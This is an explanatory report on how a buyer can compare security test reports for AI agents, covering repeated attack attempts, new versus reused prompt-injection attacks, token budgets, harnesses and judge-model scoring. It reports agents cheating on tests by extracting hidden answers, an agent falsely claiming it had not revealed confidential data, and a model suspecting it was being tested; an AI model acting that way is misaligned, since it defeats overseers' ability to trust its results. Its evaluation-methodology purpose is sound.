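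The hospital's original figures of 5% and 2% are averages over every attack tried, which makes them harder to interpret than L. If tester A had added 200 weak attacks that all failed, its average would have dropped from 5% to 2.5% even though the agent was the same. A report should therefore give the success rate of the best attack as well as the average.

### How repeated attempts change a result

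Attackers can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the true rates are the reverse of those in the hospital's reports, so that 2% of single attempts succeed against agent A and 5% succeed against agent B.

| Attempts | Chance of breaking agent A at least once | Chance of breaking agent B at least once |
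|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% |

Agent A is stronger in every row. But if its tester makes 100 attempts and agent B's tester makes only 10, their chances of reporting a break are 87% and 40%, so agent B, the weaker agent, looks safer. Agent B's tester would have to make about 40 attempts to match the 87% chance.

A clean record is also stronger evidence when testers have made more attempts. If 10 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. After 100 failures in a row, the upper limit is about 3%.

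Real attempts rarely fit the formula this neatly. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate across five tasks rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts, whereas the formula would give almost 100%. The formula's result is too high because success rates differed widely between tasks. If five tasks had success rates of 95%, 90%, 90%, 10% and 0%, the average would also be 57%, but 25 attempts would raise it only to about 79%, because attacks on the last task would still always fail. Testers should therefore apply the formula to each task separately. The formula's result can also be too low. CAISI repeated the same attacks, but an attacker who learns from each failure will do better on later attempts.

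It is easy to overlook the number of attempts behind a published score. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports how UK AISI tested that model on expert-level hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of them on a single attempt, and 90.5% when one success in five attempts was enough. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4% and 71.4%. A reader who set the older model's five-attempt score beside the newer model's single-attempt score would get the order wrong. (The margins of error run from 13 to 20 points, so even the matched comparison is loose.)

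The same card uses several rules for OpenAI's own tests. A hacking puzzle counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts, and a simulated network if it succeeds at least once in 16. For a set of common web vulnerabilities, OpenAI reports the single-attempt rate to measure consistency. Under the 16-attempt rule, a model that can break into a network only 5% of the time has a 56% chance of passing. Irregular, one of the outside testers, found that GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios (64%) at least once but succeeded in only 26% of attempts on average, so a summary could truthfully report either percentage.

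Whether anyone broke an agent stops being useful information once testers have made enough attempts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attacks on 13 leading models and broke every model at least once. The average was about 19,000 attempts per model, enough to give a 98% chance of breaking an agent that fails only once in 5,000 independent attempts. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, so a buyer could still learn from the counts.

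Testers can avoid most of these problems by reporting results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The hospital can then compare both agents at the largest of these numbers that both testers reached, though this means ignoring some results from the tester that made more attempts.

Another remedy is to report cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, as Irregular proposes in UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. At $5 an attempt, breaking agent A would cost about $250 and breaking agent B about $100, however many attempts each tester made. Buyers can use this measure to judge whether an attack would be worth the money. But a tester with no successes can't calculate it, and one with only two or three will get an unreliable figure.

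### Reused attacks and new ones

The number of attempts means little if the attacks are out of date. In early 2025, CAISI published results from using the AgentDojo benchmark to test an agent built on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than the previous version, and the strongest standard attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI staff then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some tasks in AgentDojo's office setting and testing them on others. The strongest new attack worked on 81% of the test tasks.

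The 70-point gap in the earlier example is therefore realistic. A tester that reused the standard attacks would have reported that the agent was fairly robust, while one that wrote its own would have reported that it was very weak. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack settings, so they did not just exploit a quirk of the practice tasks. These results come from one old model and can't be used to predict how much a new attack would raise the success rate on a current agent. But they show that whether a tester reuses attacks or writes new ones can matter more than any difference in headline rates that a buyer is likely to see.

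In the contest data, CAISI found that attacks which broke the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. If two testers pooled only the attacks developed against the weaker agent, the test would be easy for the stronger one. Testers might share attacks more fairly by pooling those developed against each agent, with the same effort spent on each.

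### Computing budgets

Testers also decide how much computing to use, usually measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This budget limits how far the agent being tested can get with a long task or, if the tester uses a model to search for attacks, how much searching that model can do. Most published measurements come from tests of hacking ability, where a small budget can make a dangerous model look harmless.

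OpenAI notes in its playbook that performance on UK AISI's simulated company networks improved by up to 59% when UK AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. In a set of shorter hacking tasks, models solved about 8% only after UK AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester that stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve that 8%.

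In the institute's data, each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of points to the success rate:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

As an illustration, UK AISI describes a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, and each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, two testers who gave the model 10 million and 50 million tokens would report 17.5% and 30%.

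Readers can use such a curve to adjust one tester's score to the other's budget only if the tester has measured the slope for that model, because slopes differ. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could complete hacking tasks that take an expert about 40 minutes, and with 50 million it could complete tasks that take about 4 hours. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Giving two models the same budget therefore treats them equally but doesn't settle which is more capable, because their order may change at a larger budget.

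A tight token budget also affects long tasks first. UK AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If tester A's tasks are longer than tester B's, the same token budget limits agent A more than agent B.

There can be good reasons for a low token cap. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, UK AISI used a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness to keep its results comparable over time. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that the institute can't estimate how long tasks must be before the models start to fail. The institute says this setup understates what the models can do. A capped score may work well for tracking progress or ranking models, but it can't support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

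UK AISI handles the problem well in its published chart of results on "The Last Ones". The chart plots progress against tokens spent, and UK AISI states how many runs each part of each curve is based on. Three models had about 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens. Others had 10 or 15 runs up to 10 million but only five beyond that, and two older models stopped at 10 million. Readers can compare every model at 10 million tokens, and they know that comparisons above that are based on fewer runs and fewer models.

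More computing isn't always worth buying. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the performance of every model UK AISI tried levelled off within the institute's usual token budget. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The hospital should ask whether an appointment agent's results had stopped changing when the tester stopped, but it doesn't need to demand 100 million tokens for every test. Checking this on at least a few tasks should be affordable, since a run with a 50-million-token limit cost UK AISI about $10 on average. At that price, running 100 tasks ten times each would cost $10,000.

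### Working time and access

Human testers need time to learn how an agent works, but often get little. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators have had access to unreleased models for anywhere from less than a week to more than 20 business days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed.

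Access varies between companies as well. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked them for the longest continuous period they had given any outside tester before a release. OpenAI said two to three weeks, Google DeepMind said three to five, and xAI said more than five. The companies reported these figures themselves, and each figure covers only the tester who got the longest access. xAI didn't name its testers, so nobody outside can judge what they did with the time.

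Calendar time is a poor measure of a test's depth unless the report also states how many testers there were and how skilled they were. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A less experienced team might have worked for a month and reported that the safeguards held. The hospital would learn more from staff hours, broken down by type of expertise, than from the length of the contract.

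Testers also differ in what they can see and change. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three degrees of access to a model:

- black-box, where testers send requests and read the outputs
- grey-box, where they also see some internal signals or can retrain the model on their own data
- white-box, where they can inspect and alter the model's internal workings

With deeper access, a tester can find failures that they would miss by sending requests alone, which brings L closer to V. The tester can also do things that no outside attacker could. If tester A had white-box access and tester B did not, a criminal who can only send email to the hospital may be unable to exploit some of the failures in tester A's report.

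A long access period can make the scope harder to match, because a vendor may keep changing its model while the tester works. Charnock and colleagues warn that the version an evaluator receives 20 business days before release may differ too much from the final one. A tester can do most of the exploratory work on the early version, then rerun its best attacks on the released one.

### One harness for every agent, or one for each

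The harness can determine whether an agent finishes a task. On OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.5 did better when its harness used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long task so that the model keeps the relevant details. A tester who left compaction out would have measured the harness's limits as much as the model's. OpenAI also points to the CORE-Bench benchmark, where switching to Anthropic's Claude Code harness changed both the scores and the cost.

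Using one harness for every model is even-handed, but it may understate what some of them can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave every model the same harness, with 5 to 30 million tokens per run and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. The harness summarised earlier work once the running record passed 130,000 tokens, a limit chosen to suit the model with the smallest memory, so a model with a larger memory would lose detail earlier than necessary. Similarly, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark from Fudan University, compares six systems "under matched prompts and budgets", but the same wording may suit some models better than others.

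Tuning a harness for each model avoids this handicap but changes what the tester is comparing. The result now describes the model and harness together, and it also reflects how well the tester tuned each one. Suppose two models get these scores on the same dangerous tasks:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 50% | 45% | 50% |

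Model B appears more dangerous than model A with harness 1, but less dangerous with harness 2. If each model is tested with the harness that suits it better, model A scores 10 points higher. Each of these three comparisons is fair by its own standard.

OpenAI's playbook allows one shared harness or a small standard set for controlled comparisons. If testers tune a separate harness for each model, they should label the result a comparison of whole systems. OpenAI asks those testing its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, so that no result rests only on a stripped-down set-up. If scores are still rising at the end of the budget, testers should report them as a lower bound.

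This prevents some misleading comparisons, but leaves the tester with choices that could decide the ranking. OpenAI doesn't say how to combine results from several standard harnesses. Taking each model's best score comes closest to what a capable attacker would do, but it favours models that get a lucky run, and more so as the number of harnesses grows. Choosing the harnesses is also difficult, because a model may perform best in its own developer's harness. A set containing Codex and no rival product could therefore favour OpenAI. Running every model in every developer's harness would reduce that advantage but make testing more expensive.

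The hospital's problem is simpler in one respect because it is buying a finished agent, and the vendor has already chosen the harness. But the same dilemma applies to the software that testers may use to generate and repeat attacks. Identical attack software would be easy to standardise but might suit one agent's weaknesses better than the other's. It would be more realistic to give both testers the same starting software and the same number of hours and tokens to adapt it to their agent. Equal hours won't produce equal results if one team is more skilled, but both teams will at least have had time to adapt their attacks.

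### Labels for depth

A buyer might want a simple label that shows how thorough a test was. The most developed proposal is the AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026). The levels describe how much confidence an auditor can have in conclusions about a company's safety and security practices.

| Level | Typical duration | Access | Testing work | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
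| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with the option to switch off filters, and some internal information | Private tests for dangerous abilities and limited attacks | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, safety documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | Repeats of some company tests, and extensive, targeted attacks | $1 million or more |
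| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models and the authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring and detailed study of the models' internal workings | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, including surprise inspections | Checks on the hardware itself, and attacks on the verification methods | Several million dollars a year |

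Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. When they wrote, they considered only level 1 achievable. They recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They also say what each level can miss. At level 1, for example, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value and may overlook abilities that only sophisticated testing would reveal.

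Two audits at the same level can involve very different amounts of testing. The levels don't specify a number of attacks, a token budget or a minimum number of staff hours, and they don't define "limited" or "extensive" attacks. A level 1 audit could involve three weeks of running old attacks or three months of writing new ones. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits, although its subject was the company's own risk assessment. So two vendors could both advertise level 1 even if only one of them had let anyone attack its agent.

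This reflects a difference in purpose more than a defect. Brundage and colleagues want to know whether a whole company manages its risks well, and argue that a good result for one product can mislead people about the rest, while the hospital wants to know how well two products withstand attack. The hospital could require a minimum level, for instance by excluding vendors that have no level 1 audit, and then ask for the details of the tests.

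The three access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose are narrower and easier to apply. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The levels describe what a tester could examine, so equal labels would at least indicate similar access. They don't show how much testing took place, and buyers could easily confuse AL1 with AAL-1, the abbreviation for the first assurance level.

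### What a report should disclose about depth

OpenAI asks testers to state the turns, tokens, attempts, elapsed time and cost behind a result, and UK AISI calls for similar openness about limits. A report on an agent's security needs a few more details before a buyer can compare it with another. At a minimum, it should disclose:

- **Attempts:** the number for each task, whether one success was enough to count, and the results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts where the tester went that far.
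- **Attacks:** how many the tester reused, adapted or wrote for this agent, and the success rate of the best one as well as the average.
- **People:** staff hours, split between preparing attacks and running them, and the relevant expertise of the team.
- **Access:** the dates, the versions tested, and what the testers could see, change or switch off.
- **Computing:** the limit on tokens, steps or spending for each attempt, for both the agent and any software that generated attacks.
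- **Harness:** which one the tester used on each side, how it handled long tasks, and how much time went into tuning it.
- **Stopping point:** why testing ended, and whether success rates were still rising or new weaknesses still turning up.
- **Fixes:** whether the results come from before or after the vendor repaired what the tester found.

The last item matters because Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to let companies fix problems before publication. A vendor that paid for a deep test and repaired 20 flaws could publish a cleaner report than a vendor that didn't repair the three flaws its tester found. The hospital should ask for the results from before and after the repairs, along with evidence that the tester tried again once the repairs were made.

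A vendor can disclose all of this without explaining how any attack worked. If it declines on security grounds, the hospital can ask for the numbers alone. If the vendor still doesn't provide the numbers for attempts, attacks and staff hours, the hospital can use the report to learn about failures the tester found, but shouldn't count a low attack success rate in the agent's favour.

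## How far testers differ on the same system

Even if the hospital's two reports matched in scope and depth, differences between the testers could explain some of the gap between 5% and 2%. Measuring that part requires several testers to test the same system, or several scorers to mark the same runs. Government institutes have done most of this work since 2024, and independent researchers later added larger studies of scoring.

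### Three institutes and one language model

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on the same public question sets. The model did not act as an agent in these tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), to which all three belonged, published their scores on two of the sets. GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer. The F1 score for SQuAD2.0 combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer the model gave).

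| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples, no step-by-step reasoning |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples, no step-by-step reasoning |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions tuned to the test, no examples, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer in different ways, and they allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning. A model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong if the software extracts the wrong number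 or the model reaches its text limit before stating the answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so about three fifths of the errors in its first result (6.3 points out of 10.1) came from the test set-up rather than the model.

The SQuAD2.0 scores differ because the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much prompting mattered. The US team spent extra time on its prompt, and the model scored 9.4 points higher with it than with the UK team's. Both scores are valid, the UK's as a rough measure of what the model does with plain instructions and the US's as a measure of what it can do after some work on the prompt.

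A buyer who saw only the published scores could not tell a bug from a deliberate choice. These teams met every week, used the same model and questions, and still needed one another's logs to find the bug. Two commercial testers working for rival vendors would normally share neither code nor logs, so a similar bug could easily go unnoticed and affect their reported scores. The model is old and both question sets were already too easy for good models, so the size of these gaps is a poor guide to how far testers would differ on today's agents. However, software can misread a strong model's answers just as easily.

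### Human and machine scorers on the same runs

The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, moved on to agents. The organisers wanted to improve testing methods, not rank models, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered hacking.

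For fraud and leaks, the Singapore institute ran all the main tests. It gave two agents 156 tasks in English and the same tasks in eight other languages, running each once. Some tasks were malicious requests, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless requests involving a file or web page that contained an injected instruction. The rest seemed harmless but were easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. Staff from the participating institutes marked the runs as passes or fails, and two judge models (AI models used as scorers) marked them separately. Because one institute ran the agents, the results show differences in scoring but not other differences between testing teams.

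In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, human graders passed the stronger agent on 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one on 14% to 35%. One judge model disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks (about 23% on average), and the other on 23% to 41% (about 28% on average).

Some of these disagreements were about whether the task was malicious. When a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, the human scorers treated the request as a crime, while the judge models treated it as an ordinary transfer. Others arose when an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The humans failed it for partial compliance, while some judge models passed it because it never completed the harm. A few verdicts were self-contradictory. In one, the judge model noted that the agent had started the task but classified the response as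 an outright refusal.

How testers count partial compliance could be enough to reverse the hospital's comparison. Suppose tester A counts it as a successful attack and tester B does not. In 3 of tester B's 50 attacks, agent B opened the patient file that a malicious email asked for but stopped before sending it. By tester A's rule, agent B's attack success rate is 4 in 50, or 8% rather than 2%, which is worse than agent A's 5%. A tester might choose tester B's rule because an agent that stops to ask may never have gone through with the harm, or tester A's because opening the file may already have broken the hospital's privacy policy. The hospital can use whichever rule fits its concerns, as long as it applies the same one to both agents.

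A disagreement rate does not show which way a judge model errs. Let a be the share of all runs that the judge model passed and the humans failed, and b the share that it failed and the humans passed. Then:

judge's pass rate = human pass rate + a − b

disagreement rate = a + b

If humans pass 46% of runs and the judge model disagrees with them on 23%, its pass rate could be anywhere from 23% (if all its errors are too strict) to 69% (if all are too lenient). It could also be 46%, if the two kinds of error cancel out. A tester can estimate the human pass rate by having people check a random sample of runs, then subtracting the share the judge model wrongly passed from its pass rate and adding the share it wrongly failed. For instance, if the judge model's pass rate is 69% and people find that it wrongly passed 12 of 100 sampled runs and wrongly failed 3, the corrected estimate is 60%.

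Seah and colleagues found that both judge models were usually more lenient than people, but stricter on the Mandarin tasks. In Farsi, one judge model was mostly too lenient about fraud and more often too strict about leaks. A fixed correction based on one set of tasks may therefore make scores on another set less accurate. The human marks are also an imperfect reference. Annotators sometimes disagreed about the same run, and some chose "not applicable" where others forced a pass or a fail.

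The pass rates also reflect competence, not only safety. Under the exercise's rules, an agent that could not work a tool in a harmless task failed the safety test, and about 30% of the harmless English tasks ended in execution failures. Incompetence can also make an agent seem safer. The Canadian team found that the agents resisted injected instructions better in Farsi than in English, and suspected that this was because they were worse at following Farsi instructions. A more capable agent might resist them less.

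With 156 tasks, a two-point difference in pass rate is about three tasks. The disagreement rates come from judge models of early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. Even with a better judge model, someone still has to specify whether partial compliance counts as failure.

### Which settings changed the hacking results

For the hacking half of the exercise, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, called E and F, on two benchmarks of security puzzles. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles, and Intercode has 79 that proved much easier. The testers first ran a common baseline, with 10 attempts at each puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then changed particular settings and held the others fixed. A statistical model estimated how much each setting affected the success rate, allowing for differences in puzzle difficulty.

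The choice of benchmark mattered most. In the baseline for the prompt comparison, Model E solved 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Two testers could therefore both report "success on security puzzles" for Model E and differ by 57 points. Two alternative prompts lowered the models' Intercode scores by up to 6 points, but the statistical model found no significant effect from prompts overall. It found none from removing individual tools either. A higher temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced Model E's success rate but not Model F's. (The report's closing summary swaps the two names, but its detailed results consistently point to Model E.)

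These results are not enough to conclude that testers need to agree only on the tasks. The offices had time to try only two new prompts between them, and the margins of error were wide. Removing the tools was also a mild change, because Python and the command line stayed installed on the machine and the models soon found another way to reach them. Without the Python tool, however, token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F, so under a tight token limit the missing tool might well have reduced the success rate too. On SQuAD2.0, a different prompt had made a 9-point difference.

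Testers seem to need the same tasks to get comparable scores, and they should check whether other settings matter for the agents they are testing. Seah and colleagues recommend trying different settings on a handful of representative tasks before the full test. If changing a setting hardly affects the scores, each team can choose its own value and report it.

Even when two agents are given the same tasks, faults in those tasks can affect them unequally. A keyword search found signs of a broken test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle told the models to use a file called encrypt.txt when the actual file was encrypt.py, which caused 4 of one model's 10 attempts to fail. The search doesn't prove that a fault caused every failure it flagged, and a stronger model might have found a way around the faults. But the two rates differ so much that the faults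 may have lowered one model's score more than the other's.

### Two institutes build the same test separately

In 2026, the Singapore and Korean institutes ran a test that comes much closer to the hospital's situation. They agreed on 12 office scenarios, but each built its own harness, tools and simulated data. Both then ran the same three agents 10 times on every scenario, with the same judge model and scoring criteria. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) reports the results. None of the scenarios involved an attacker. In one, the agent has to arrange a meeting with a partner company and summarise their last meeting, without revealing that its own side is thinking of suing.

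The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did the whole task correctly and handled all the data safely. (The model names have nothing to do with those in the earlier exercise.)

| Scenarios written by | Model | Singapore's set-up | Korea's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
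| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within 5 points of each other, and both institutes ranked the models in the same order on each set of scenarios. This is the most encouraging evidence so far that separate testers can reach comparable results, but the conditions were favourable because the two teams planned the work together and shared the scoring.

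The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the institutes differ by 23 points. Almost all of that gap comes from whether Model B completed its tasks correctly. Singapore found it fully safe in 100% of runs and Korea in 98.3%, but Singapore found it fully correct in 58.3% and Korea in 35.0%. On correctness alone, Model B came first of the three models in Singapore's set-up and last in Korea's. A buyer who wanted the most competent assistant would therefore have got opposite advice from the two institutes, although their advice about leaks would have been the same.

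Part of any gap between two testers' results is chance, because an agent may take a different path each time it runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers 60,000 runs of six combinations of model and harness. Scores from single runs of the same combination varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even at temperature zero, the least random setting. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when 50 tasks were repeated under unchanged conditions, the result varied on 18% of them for one model and 46% for another. The average score over all tasks barely moved, because improvements and failures cancelled out. Two testers who compare their results task by task should therefore expect many disagreements from chance alone.

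Each percentage in the Singapore–Korea table is based on only 52 to 60 runs, so chance could easily account for the five small gaps. If the runs were independent, a gap as large as Model B's would arise by chance in about 1 in 100 comparisons, and the probability of at least one such gap in six comparisons would be about 6%. The separately built environments are therefore more likely than chance to explain Model B's gap.

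Singapore's exclusion of some runs explains much of the remaining difference between the institutes on the Korean scenarios. Singapore's set-up cut off 17 of its 180 runs on these scenarios for exceeding a limit and left them out of the percentages, while Korea's set-up cut off none. If the 17 runs are counted as failures, Singapore's percentages become 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%, and the largest gap between the institutes falls from 4.7 points to 1.7.

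The shared scoring also worked far better than in the earlier exercise. People rechecked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge model on 99.3% of the individual criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. Baek and colleagues had broken each task into 5 to 15 factual yes-or-no questions. For example, they would ask whether any email contained an API key (a password for software) rather than whether the agent had disclosed "sensitive information". The judge model was newer and the tasks were different, so the questions may not explain all of the improvement.

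A judge model also looks more reliable when agreement is measured by question rather than by run. Singapore's 99.3% agreement means three disagreements in 408 questions, but these affected about one run in 12. An average agreement rate can hide errors that fall mostly on one agent. In Korea's sample, the judge model disagreed with people on 1.5% of the questions about Model A and 8.1% of those about Model B.

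### Consistent judges that miss serious failures

A judge model can give the same verdict when asked twice and still often disagree with another scoring method, so the consistency that testers sometimes cite to defend a judge proves little. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) recorded 2,160 conversations in which agents handled airline and retail customers, then scored each one in several ways. A judge model repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, on only 56.2% of conversations. Two scorers that each passed half the conversations at random would agree on 50%.

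The judge model read the conversation, while the benchmark checked what had happened to the data. In one case, a customer asked to cancel a reservation, and the agent did so even though the airline's policy prohibited cancelling it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge model passed it.

Two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change in 11. The judge model passed at least 10 of those 11, even when it had the policy document. A stronger judge model passed 6 without the document. With the document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that people considered correct. A simple rule without AI caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a database change and whether one had occurred.

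The rule had the advantage of advance information about which tasks called for a change, which a company watching a live agent usually lacks. The rule also can't detect when an agent makes the wrong change in a task that did call for one, such as cancelling the wrong booking. It caught all 11 failures, but with so few cases, it could still miss up to 24% of such failures at 95% confidence.

In a planned test, though, the tester writes the tasks and knows what should happen. The hospital's testers could check the appointment database for changes that no authorised person requested, and use the judge model only for questions that need interpretation, such as whether an email reveals a diagnosis.

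### When an agent exploits the test

A scoring rule can change a result by more than any difference between testers described so far. When METR excluded successes that GPT-5.4 achieved by exploiting the test, its estimate for the model roughly halved. The rule matters even more for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

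METR's estimates of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on how METR counts runs in which the model cheated. Under its standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, METR estimates that the model can complete tasks that take a person about 11 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those runs raises the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes raises it to more than 270 hours, far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement.

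Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may underestimate its ability. Discarding the runs avoids that assumption but leaves no data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do. To rank models, the testers could agree on METR's standard rule, but they would also need to give the same instructions and search equally thoroughly for cheating. METR believes that prompt and task wording affects how often a model cheats, and a tester who never looks for cheating will report the highest score.

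The cheating itself matters to the hospital, because an agent that breaks the rules of a test to get a better score may also break the hospital's rules to finish a task. The testers should report how often the agent cheated separately from the pass rate.

### Checks on the scoring

The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, issued its first joint guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) allows prompts and settings to differ between models if the aim is to find out what each can do, but advises evaluators to always use the same scoring criteria and graders. The guidance covers automated tests of language models. It excludes attacks on safeguards and tests of agents, although it states that many of its practices also apply to agents. Members plan to give particular attention to agents in their next guidance, according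 to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Until then, a reader with two reports can put these questions to each tester:

1. What exactly counts as a failure? The rule should cover an agent that starts a harmful task and stops, one that asks a question first, and one that tries to do harm but is blocked.
2. Did the tester score the agent's actions or its own account of them? In one of Baek and colleagues' runs, an agent told a customer about confidential risk flags on their account, then reported that it had not revealed them.
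3. What happened to runs that crashed, timed out or never reached the risky step? In Korea's set-up, 19% of the safety questions about Model C on the Korean scenarios never applied, mostly because the agent had not got far enough. The tester should give the number and show the result with those runs both included and excluded.
4. Who checked the judge model? NAAIMES recommends comparing automated scores with human judgement on a representative sample. For a comparison, the tester should report wrong passes and wrong fails separately for each agent.
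5. How did the tester look for cheating, and how much does the score change under a different rule?
6. Has anyone shown that every task can be completed in the environment the agent was given?
7. Did the agent show signs of knowing that it was being tested? OpenAI cites a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, of whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed clear signs of suspecting a test in 52% of the samples.

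Better still, the two testers can score some of each other's runs. The hospital would ask both vendors to release transcripts and records of what the agents did, with any confidential attack details removed. A random sample would contain few successful attacks, since tester A had only 10 in 200 and tester B one in 50, so the testers should exchange all the successes and borderline cases, plus a random selection of the rest. Even if they agreed on all 50 randomly chosen runs, they could still disagree on up to about 6% of such runs at 95% confidence, which is too imprecise to explain a gap of three points. The hospital might therefore ask them to rescore all 250 runs, which would take a few days. Rescoring would show how many of the three points come from the scoring rules, but not whether tester A's attacks were stronger than tester B's.

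## Putting different testers' results on one scale

Matching scope, depth and scoring makes two testers more alike, but leaves some difference between them, and nothing in either report shows how large it is. To see what information is missing, it helps to write any test result as a sum:

result = average + vendor effect + tester effect + vendor–tester interaction + noise

The vendor effect is how far one vendor's agent lies above or below the average agent, which is what the hospital wants to know. The tester effect is how far one tester's results lie above or below the average tester's on every agent it examines. The interaction is any effect specific to one pairing of tester and vendor, for instance if the tester knows that vendor's product well or has built its attack tools around the model inside it. Noise is random variation in the results.

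Let y_Aa be the attack success rate that tester A found on agent A, and y_Bb the rate that tester B found on agent B. The gap between the hospital's two reports is then:

y_Aa − y_Bb = (v_A − v_B) + (t_a − t_b) + (c_Aa − c_Bb) + noise

Here v, t and c are the vendor, tester and interaction effects. The hospital knows only the left-hand side, which is 3 points. Adding any number to v_A − v_B and subtracting it from t_a − t_b would leave the equation true, however many attacks the testers made.

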